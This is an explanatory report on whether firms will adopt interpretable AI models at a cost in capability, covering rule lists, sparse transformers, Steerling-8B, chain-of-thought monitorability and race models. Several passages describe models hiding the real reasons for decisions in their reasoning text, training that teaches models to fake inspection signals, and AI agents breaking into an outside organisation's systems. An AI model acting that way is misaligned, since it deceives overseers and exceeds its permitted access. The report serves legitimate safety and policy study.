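# Market incentives for adopting interpretable AI models when they cost some capability

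## What is an interpretable model, and what might it cost its developer?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a written question, into an output, such as a decision or an answer. Most of its rules are not written by hand but come from a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the data or earn a high score. The largest language models have many billions of weights, and even their developers can follow only fragments of the computation. Researchers call a model interpretable if it is small or orderly enough for a person to follow from input to output. A company that builds an interpretable model may have to accept lower accuracy or spend more to build and run it. Whether companies competing for customers will accept these drawbacks depends largely on who bears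 them and who benefits from the model being interpretable.

### One loan application, three kinds of model

A model is interpretable by design when its developers build it so that people can read its own computation, without a separate explanation added later. For example, a bank could approve or reject loan applications with a points sheet: two points for a missed payment in the past year, two for debts above 40% of income, one for less than a year in the current job, and rejection at three points or more. An applicant who missed a payment and recently changed jobs scores three, and the bank turns her down. She can check the sum herself and see that the sheet has no line for religion. Because the sheet is the whole model, the reasons it shows are the reasons for the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that developers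 need not guess which conditions to include, since an algorithm can search the data for the short list that predicts best. What counts as readable varies by field, and Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition exists.

The bank could instead buy a neural network that combines hundreds of facts about each applicant through a great many weights. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its internal computation in useful detail. To give the applicant a reason, the bank adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. This method is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Another method is to search for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, which might show that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

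Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because if the simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, the bank could use the simple one instead. An explanation that agrees with the original for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%. Even where the outputs agree, the two models may use different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay revised in 2026, describes a test on an image-recognition model. After researchers scrambled the model's last layer, fifteen popular methods for highlighting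 the important parts of a picture still produced plausible highlights. Adebayo's company, Guide Labs, builds interpretable language models and has an interest in that result. Post-hoc explanation can still be useful, and it has an important commercial advantage because the developer can leave the opaque model exactly as it is.

Finally, the bank could give the application to a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. In the loan case, this text reads like a loan officer's memo, with a line on income, a line on debts and a verdict. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why such text can carry real information. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, data pass upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and the results of the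 upper layers can return to the lower ones only as written text. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its steps, but the architecture doesn't force it to.

A loan decision is probably one of the easier tasks, and even there a model's chain of thought can mislead. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, that attribute was the applicant's religion, stated in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, rejected one application and approved the other without citing religion in its chain of thought. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one case and tolerable in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from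 minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed with religion, the chain of thought cited religion only 12.4% of the time, so a bank officer who read every one would have had little chance of noticing the bias.

Anthropic had found something similar in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic conceded that those questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave five reasoning models difficult problems and scored their chains of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer).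 All five scored above 95% on both for the problems they had solved. But a text can contain every step needed to reach the answer without describing the steps the model actually computed. Emmons and colleagues did not try to measure whether the two matched, because nobody can yet read the computation well enough to compare them.

A chain of thought offers what is usually called monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from what they can observe, mainly the chain of thought itself. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also counts the system's actions and outputs as evidence. Monitorability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the overseer as well as the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for it: (1) the text must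 exist and be necessary for complex reasoning; (2) it must be in readable human language; (3) it must reflect the actual computation; (4) a monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour in it; and (5) reading it must work better than watching actions alone. The points sheet meets the first three conditions automatically, because the reader has the computation itself.

The conditions can also lapse. Korbak and colleagues warn that training which rewards a chain of thought for being short or inoffensive may weaken its connection to the model's decisions. Another threat is recurrent-depth architectures, also called looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times without writing text in between. OpenAI already reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. In pre-release tests of models, described in *Evidence & Trends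 in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue as models grow more intelligent. Developers gave up little or no capability to get readable reasoning, because writing out the steps made models more capable. If opaque reasoning becomes the more capable kind, developers will have to give up some capability to keep reasoning readable.

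### The forms of the tax

Safety researchers call this kind of cost a tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the online forum where much of this vocabulary developed, notes that the word covers developers' time, extra computing and lower performance as well as money. The interpretability tax is the capability, computing power or money that a developer gives up to make a model interpretable. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delayed release. Interpretability adds at least two more items, a higher cost of use and exposure of the developer's secrets.

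The most disputed cost is lost performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had few connections to trace. Zeroing more weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must always exist, and has a good case for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. The measured loss varies greatly with the kind of model.

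Training an interpretable model can also take more computing power. Gao and colleagues had to train their models from scratch, and call them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". Deployment is a separate, recurring expense. A reasoning model produces its chain of thought piece by piece, and each piece takes time and money. Davies and Bearman note that removing this bottleneck could make models significantly more efficient and capable, which gives competing developers a reason to try.

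An interpretable model can also take more engineering time, because readability is a constraint and constrained problems are generally harder to solve. Someone who knows lending has to decide which conditions belong on the points sheet and what a loan officer would understand, and Rudin observes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. A language model requires more preparation. Before training its interpretable model, Guide Labs built a system to label text with concepts that people can understand. It released a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that uses 16,790 such labels.

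The last item, exposed trade secrets, has little to do with computing. Rudin compares COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. The rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county, but Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from them, since anyone who has read them can use them for free. Rivals can also benefit from a developer's chains of thought by training their own models on them. The developer's loss depends, though, on who can read the model. COMPAS would apparently count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. A developer can protect its secrets by letting only its own staff read an interpretable model, but then its customers learn nothing about how the model works.

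### Who gains, and who pays

The developer benefits mainly by finding faults. One of the models that Gao and colleagues studied had to close nested lists in computer code. They traced the few connections responsible and saw that the model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that in a long list the signal would fade and the model would close the list wrongly. The model made that error, and so did opaque models of similar ability when given the same kind of list. Rudin reports a comparable benefit from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. The corrected models predicted better, so interpretability improved performance in that case.

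Interpretable models let customers check outputs. A loan officer with a points sheet can see that the sheet omits a relevant fact, such as an inheritance the applicant is about to receive, and can allow for it. Interpretable models also make clerical errors easier to catch. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error about 73% of the time, and an official who sees only the final score can't tell which forms contain errors.

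The remaining gains go to people who neither built the model nor bought it. One is the loan applicant, who did not choose the bank's model. Others may have no connection to the transaction. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of outside organisations. In the best known, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity, had it been running. In that case, a readable chain of thought would probably have benefited Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI designed its model.

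Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price doesn't reflect. Rudin calls this a conflict of responsibility. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. Developers usually bear some of the harm themselves (the agents in the Hugging Face incident also broke into OpenAI's own systems), but other people bear enough of it to distort developers' choice of design.

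Suppose an interpretable design costs its developer $10 million, saves it $3 million in debugging, is worth $4 million to customers, and spares third parties $6 million in accidents. Society gains $13 million for $10 million, but the developer declines the design because it gains at most $7 million, even if it can charge customers for the full $4 million. The gap between the developer's interest and society's is probably wider in practice, because the developer bears the full loss of a trade secret, while part of that loss is a gain to the rivals and customers who learn it. However, as Rudin concedes, a firm that expects to lose its secrets may never build the model.

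Whether a developer's private gains from an interpretable design cover the tax depends on the size of the tax, on rivals, on buyers and on rules. A developer that accepts the tax may lose customers to a rival that does not. Leike thinks firms in highly competitive markets cannot bear a significant tax, and Davies and Bearman suspect that most leading developers value monitorability but hesitate to accept the tax without assurance that competitors will too. Buyers determine how much of the $4 million becomes revenue. A bank that has to justify its rejections may pay extra for a points sheet, while a programmer who only wants working code may not. Rules can make the developer responsible for some of the $6 million, or bar every developer from using the cheaper option. Rudin floats a rule of the second kind, which would ban the use of an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an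 interpretable one performs equally well. That rule would exclude opaque models from many loan decisions, but it would not apply to a language model whose interpretable version is less capable.

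## How much capability does an interpretable design give up?

An interpretable model can usually predict loan defaults about as well as an opaque one, but nobody has shown that an interpretable language model can match a leading one. Researchers have measured penalties for interpretable language models ranging from a few points on a benchmark to a thousandfold increase in computing power, which the most readable design required.

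### Tabular data

Loan records are tables whose columns, such as income, missed payments, and years in the current job, each mean something to a person. Rudin argues that on data like these, once someone has prepared the columns well, neural networks and other complex methods rarely beat short rule lists or simple weighted sums by a meaningful margin. Her example from lending is a 2018 competition held by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO released records of applications for home-equity credit and asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted default, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that needed no separate explanation, and FICO gave the team a recognition award. By Rudin's account, interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data, so entrants who followed the instructions gained no performance by making their models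 opaque.

One dataset can't settle a general question, but there is a statistical reason to expect the same result elsewhere. The columns of a loan file contain overlapping information. For example, people who miss payments also tend to have high card balances. A model that ignores one column can therefore recover much of the information from another, so many quite different models end up with almost the same accuracy. Statisticians call the models within a small tolerance of the best one the Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from Guide Labs, cites work by Semenova and colleagues showing that these sets are large in practice and that their members differ widely in structure. Rudin infers that a large set probably contains a readable model, though finding it can still take a difficult search.

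A later and broader test supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. In an additive model, each column contributes a separate curve that a person can plot and inspect. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

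Unlike a table, text has no columns with fixed meanings. The meaning of a token such as "bank" varies, and the model has to construct the quantities that help predict the next word, such as the topic, the speaker, and whether a bracket is still open. Language models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they work internally, but nobody knows how to search among them for a readable one. Developers who want a readable language model therefore have to constrain its training, and this constraint reduces its capability.

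### Weight-sparse transformers

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI are probably the most readable language models so far. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is in use, so each neuron (a unit that computes one number from many others) is connected to many other neurons. The model tends to spread one concept over several neurons and to use one neuron for several concepts. Gao and colleagues trained their models as usual, but after every step they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, typically over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept widely, so training pushes it towards a single function.

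The models were trained on Python code, and the researchers wrote twenty small tests, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each test, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do well with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, carries the type forward to the end of the string. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the matching test, which is good evidence that the model relies on those units.

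Even these models are only partly readable. The team spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which it had picked because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an attempt to interpret such models one weight at a time. A language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the account against text it had not seen. The accounts passed for between 17% and 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. That is a large improvement, but about two-thirds of the nonzero weights remained unexplained even in the better case.

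Gao and colleagues could recover the capability lost by zeroing weights if they enlarged the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, and this also made the model more readable. A developer can therefore avoid the loss by using more computing power, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of comparable capability, for both training and use. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and the cost of producing each answer would rise by a similar multiple.

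Some of this multiple reflects immature methods, such as a training procedure that leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The rest comes from hardware, because AI chips fetch weights in blocks and multiply a whole block at once. When the nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is wasted. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that work on blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not close this gap, because it would need extra space for wiring to route each weight separately.

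They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while commercial models have billions. They conclude that nobody will be able to train interpretable frontier models this way. They hope instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and study them for patterns that might recur in larger ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model to mirror a dense one so that they could translate a change in a readable unit into a change in the dense model. A developer using this method could keep selling the dense model and avoid most of the loss in capability, but its customers would get a post-hoc explanation rather than an interpretable model.

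### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has tried a design meant to give up less capability, in which people can interpret the last step of the computation but not the earlier ones. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The design begins with the training text, in which Guide Labs' labelling system tags each passage with concepts from a library of 33,732, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". The model itself starts as a fairly ordinary stack of 32 transformer layers. For each position in the text, the stack produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes what the model has computed about which token belongs there. In an opaque model the hidden state goes straight to the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits the hidden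 state *h* into a sum:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The term *k* comes from the known concepts, those in the library. Each has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer gives each concept a strength between 0 and 1, multiplies the concept's list by that strength, and adds up the results. The term *u* is calculated the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts. These have no labels, and the model forms them during training to capture patterns missing from the library. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, every token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual. Suppose the token "diversify" gets a score of 6.0 in an answer about savings. The concept layer might show that the known concept "Risk and Danger" contributed 1.5, other known concepts 1.0, unknown concepts 2.7 and the residual 0.8. An operator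 can reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model.

To keep the concepts meaningful, Guide Labs penalises the model during training when it assigns the wrong known concepts to a passage and when the unknown concepts duplicate the known ones. It also blanks out the residual at random so the model can't depend on it too heavily. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts feed into any one prediction, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

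People can read only part of such a model. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from the concept layer. This figure includes the unknown concepts, so the share that carries a human label must be smaller. Another company post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is too strong for a model with a residual and 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The 32 layers underneath are as hard to follow as those of any other transformer, and the technical paper does not claim otherwise. If a bank used such a model, a loan officer could see that "Risk and Danger" had counted against an applicant, but would need another method to find out which facts in the application had activated that concept, and the method Guide Labs supplies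 gives an estimate.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

A design that lowers capability by 5% in small models might lower it by 50% in large ones, so Guide Labs tested how the reduction changes with model size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares four families of small models. Two families generate one token at a time, as most language models do. The other two are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens a block at a time, as Steerling-8B does. One family of each type has the concept layer and the other doesn't.

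For each family, Guide Labs set four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model on each, giving the smaller models more text so that the total stayed about the same. The smallest models have too little capacity and the largest see too little text, so the best model for a given budget lies somewhere between. Guide Labs then fitted a curve through the best models:

*L* = *a* × *C*<sup>*α*</sup>

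Here *L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error, *C* is the computing budget, and *a* and *α* are constants to estimate from the data. The exponent *α* is negative, and the more negative it is, the faster the loss falls as the budget grows. If interpretability reduced capability more at larger scales, the families with the concept layer would have exponents closer to zero.

Models with a concept layer had scaling exponents further from zero than their backbones, which are the same models without the layer. The exponents were −0.070 against −0.060 for models that generate one token at a time, and −0.072 against −0.053 for diffusion models. Guide Labs describes the layer's effect on the exponents as "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and denies that it makes scaling less effective.

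The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that much. An exponent describes how fast the loss falls, not how large the gap is at a given budget. When two exponents differ, the gap changes with the budget. Guide Labs itself attributes the steeper slopes to a distortion at small model sizes. The library contains the same number of concepts at every model size, so in the smallest model, which has a backbone of 9 million parameters, the concept layer makes up about 89% of the whole. This handicap fades as the models grow, which makes the improvement look faster than it would among models of commercial size.

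Other estimates from the same experiment are less stable. A second fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. For the models that write one token at a time, this loss is 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it. Interpretable models would then end up far better than opaque ones, which is hard to believe. The 90% interval around the lower estimate runs from about 0.61 to 1.36, so the data barely constrain it. The concept layer also makes the ideal model size grow faster with the budget in one pair of families and slower in the other.

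The compute budgets also differ somewhat between the opaque families (6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations) and the interpretable ones (10<sup>19</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>). The interpretable range starts higher because the concept layer distorted the results too much at the lowest budget. Together, the budgets span about a fiftyfold range. The paper claims three orders of magnitude, which the experiment reaches only if one counts Steerling-8B itself.

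Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computing power as the largest budget in the experiment. Guide Labs predicted from the small models alone that its loss would be 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct token roughly 10% less probability than expected. That is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, and it would help a developer decide whether to pay for a larger interpretable model. But it covers only the interpretable family, so it doesn't measure how well an opaque model would have done with the same resources.

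### What the benchmark scores can show

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from other developers, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A more direct test would compare it with a model that had the same data and training but no concept layer. Over seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6% and the six peers together average 57.8%. The shortfall is about 11% of the peers' score, in line with the company's claim of approximately 10%. The peers' scores vary widely, and Steerling-8B beats Meta's LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but trails OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) by almost 16 points. The peers all date from 2023 to 2025, so being competitive with them is far from being competitive with the models that companies buy today.

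These scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the concept layer. The peers had more computing power, which gave them an advantage, and different training data, which could have helped either side. Choices unrelated to interpretability also had large effects. Guide Labs at first trained Steerling-8B on text with too many tokens masked, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell in the second half of training. In a short trial of remedies, the model scored 28.0% with heavy masking and 41.6% with a more even spread. Changing this one setting moved the score by 13.6 points, more than twice the average gap between Steerling-8B and its peers.

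The paper's clearest measurement of an interpretability tax comes from a smaller experiment in which Guide Labs trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one with a residual and one without. Without the residual, every part of a prediction has to pass through a known or an unknown concept. That model had a persistently higher loss and scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, compared with 36% for the other. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual cut the model's advantage over chance nearly in half. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B because it did not know how the penalty would grow with scale.

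The release post seems to contradict this. In it, Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B made little difference on several benchmarks. Both results may be right, because a model may need the residual while it is learning but much less afterwards, especially if the residual was randomly blanked out during training. If so, a developer could train with a residual and then remove it, and the stricter design would give up less capability than the small experiment suggests. Confirming this would take more tests on large models.

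A larger concept library also takes more parameters. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs expects this share to fall below 1% in frontier models. That forecast is for a library of constant size, but the company's stated goal is millions of concepts. Each known concept in Steerling-8B needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. A million known concepts would therefore need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model, unless Guide Labs compressed them as it already does the unknown ones.

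Guide Labs has a commercial reason to report a small loss of capability. Plant and Guo (2026) announced in *Introducing Clarity* a platform built on Steerling-8B, which the company offers by invitation as a research preview. To its credit, the company also published the statistical intervals and failed experiments that show where its case is weak.

### Are the labelled concepts the real reasons?

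A design that gives up little capability would still be of little use if the model only appeared to be interpretable. A pseudonymous LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises this worry about how Guide Labs trains its model. The post calls the training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", safety researchers' name for training a model on the same signal people rely on to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce a satisfactory signal while doing something else. Steerling-8B's concept layer, for example, might learn to display the right labels for a passage without those labels having any causal effect on the output.

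According to the technical paper, the concepts directly affect the model's output, because the output layer receives only the sum of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. If "Risk and Danger" contributes 1.5 to a token's score, removing that contribution at the last step lowers the score by exactly 1.5. Guide Labs also tested the effect on whole passages by strengthening 72 randomly chosen concepts one at a time. A language model rated how strongly each concept came through in the resulting text, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.03 without intervention and 1.07 with it, and it rose to 1.25 after further training. Before that training, about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, failed to activate at any strength.

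A weaker form of the objection still holds, and Guide Labs acknowledges it, calling it concept leakage. A concept can have a real effect on the output and still carry more information than its label suggests. The paper's example is a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The contribution of "sports" to the score would be exact, but a person who read the label would still misunderstand the reason for the output. In a loan model, a concept labelled "stable employment" could likewise carry information about religion, and the bank's records would show no sign of it.

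Guide Labs tries to limit leakage by feeding the correct labels, instead of the model's own guesses, into the output layer for part of the training. This appears to help the concepts' names match the words they promote. In a small model, the match stalled at about 2.6 on a five-point scale when the company phased out the correct labels early in training, compared with about 3.7 when it kept them for half of the time. Steerling-8B scores 3.77. The names mostly fit, but an auditor who needed to rule out a hidden use of religion could not rely on them alone.

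### The monitorability tax

Reasoning models offer another way to make trade-offs for readability, without a new architecture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a series of models whose initial training spanned a hundredfold range of computing power. OpenAI then gave every model the same further training in mathematics, science and programming, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which determines how long a chain of thought it writes. The company measured capability by the share of problems each model solved on three standard benchmarks, and monitorability with 13 evaluations. These test, for example, whether a second model can tell from the chain of thought that a hint changed the answer.

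Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Larger models do more computation for each token they write, so more of their reasoning can take place inside the layers without appearing in the text. A small model that reasons at length can match a large model that reasons briefly and leave a more informative record, but it uses more computing power in total. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

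OpenAI also uses "tax" to mean a loss of capability. In an invented example, a large model with brief reasoning solves 60% of a customer's problems at $1 each. A smaller model with longer reasoning also solves 60%, at $3 each, and is easier to monitor. The tax is then $2 a problem. But if the customer spent $3 a problem on the large model so that it could reason for longer, it might solve 63%. Compared with that option, the tax is three percentage points. OpenAI reports the same pattern and describes the loss of capability as small, with a much larger gain in monitorability.

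This is encouraging for anyone who hopes developers will keep reasoning readable, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the mid-sized models fell well off the trend. The benchmarks resembled the training problems, and the tax may differ on other work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter more to a customer than a few cents of computing power. OpenAI also found a cheaper supplement, which is to ask the model follow-up questions about its answer and monitor the chain of thought it writes in response. A developer would pay for this only when it had a reason to look more closely.

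These measurements also come from 2025 models. The tax will rise if monitorability keeps declining, as OpenAI expects, or if developers adopt recurrent depth, because smaller models that write out all their reasoning will then be less able to match the most capable ones.

Nobody has put these designs through a common test, so the costs in the table are in different units.

| Design | Measured cost | Scale tested | Source |
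|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule lists and additive models for tabular data | Little or no accuracy | FICO's credit data; twenty other tabular datasets | Rudin; Kruschel and colleagues |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an equally capable dense model | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Gao and colleagues |
| Concept layer with a residual (Steerling-8B) | Average score about 11% below peers that had 2 to 16 times the computing power; the concept layer's share of the gap is unknown | 8 billion parameters | *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* |
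| Concept layer without a residual | About 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% with a residual | About 1.5 billion parameters | *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* |
| Smaller reasoning model with a longer chain of thought | More computing power per answer, or slightly lower capability for the same computing power | Models spanning a hundredfold range of initial training | OpenAI |

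## When does competition push developers towards opaque models?

A developer that could make its model interpretable with a small loss of capability may still choose not to, because customers could leave for a rival's slightly more capable opaque model. If every developer accepts the same loss, customers have no better model to switch to. Few economists have modelled this choice directly. The closest models deal with safety precautions in a race, safety spending by firms that buy AI, and explanations offered to consumers or auditors.

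### Two developers

Suppose two developers share a market, and each chooses between an opaque design and an interpretable one. The figures here are invented and could be in millions of dollars a year. If both choose opaque designs, each earns 50. If only one adopts an interpretable design, it loses 10 in sales to its rival because its model is a little less capable, but gains 4, mainly by finding faults sooner. It then earns 44 and its rival earns 60. If both adopt interpretable designs, neither loses sales to the other, and each earns 54.

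| The developer's own earnings | Rival is opaque | Rival is interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is opaque | 50 | 60 |
| Developer is interpretable | 44 | 54 |

The developer earns 6 more by staying opaque, whatever the rival does. Both therefore stay opaque and earn 50 each, although each would earn 54 if both adopted interpretable models. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in safety testing. When one company tests less to release sooner, the others come under pressure to follow. All end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions hardly change. This is the core of the argument that AI safety is a market failure, where firms and customers who each choose sensibly produce a result that is worse for them all.

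The private benefit of adopting an interpretable model may grow as more developers adopt. Tools for reading one interpretable model might work on another, and auditors who had learned to inspect one could inspect both, so the developers could share the costs of tools and training. Suppose the benefit is 12 when both adopt and still 4 for a lone adopter. Once both have adopted, each earns 62 and has no reason to return to an opaque model, which would earn it 60. If both still use opaque models, neither wants to switch first, because a lone adopter still earns 44. Both outcomes are stable, so the same market could settle into either.

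Both developers stay opaque if the benefit of adopting is below the 10 in sales at stake even when both adopt. If the benefit exceeds 10 even for a lone adopter, both adopt without needing to coordinate. If it exceeds 10 only when both adopt, each developer has to guess what the other will do. With the figures above, a developer should adopt only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too, since at 75% either design brings an expected 57.5. Two developers could therefore both stay opaque even if each thinks the other will probably adopt.

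Davies and Bearman suspected that developers were waiting for assurance from their competitors. In the version with shared tools, assurance would be enough, because a developer that believes its rival will adopt interpretable models does best by adopting them too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer would still do best by breaking its promise to adopt, so the promises would need enforcement.

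Real developers differ, which makes holdouts (developers that don't adopt a practice their rivals have adopted) more likely. If one of the two sells mainly to programmers and gains only 8 when both adopt, it earns 58 by adopting and 60 by holding out. The other developer, which would have adopted alongside it, now faces an opaque rival and stays opaque too. A developer whose customers especially value interpretability can have the opposite effect. If one sells mainly to banks and gains 13 from an interpretable design even when its rival stays opaque, it earns 53 by adopting alone and 50 if neither adopts, so it adopts regardless. A rival that gains 12 when both adopt will then follow, while a rival that gains only 4 will hold out and take the extra sales. Adoption can therefore be uneven even when every developer has the same technology and would lose the same sales.

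### Races and shared danger

In the example, the lone adopter's earnings fall by 12%, from 50 to 44. In a race for a single large prize, it could lose the whole prize because of a small handicap. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the game. Each competitor has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so the one with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Enmity (*e*), also between 0 and 1, measures how much a competitor minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

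The game is easiest to solve when everyone knows everyone's capability. Let victory be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − *e*, and suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up can expect almost *s* − Δ from winning in this way, and *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. Winning is the better option whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

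*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1, if Δ/*e* is larger than that. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead lowers it to 60%. If enmity were 0.1 or less, the original lead would be long enough for complete safety.

According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can information about the other teams, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners.

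If *s* stands for how interpretable a developer makes its model, a developer with a long lead can most easily give up some capability for an interpretable design. Close rivals can do so only if the interpretability tax is small compared with the differences in capability between them, which is the case when *μ* is high. The pressure on today's developers is probably weaker than in this model of competition, because several companies sell leading models at once and a company that falls slightly behind keeps many of its customers.

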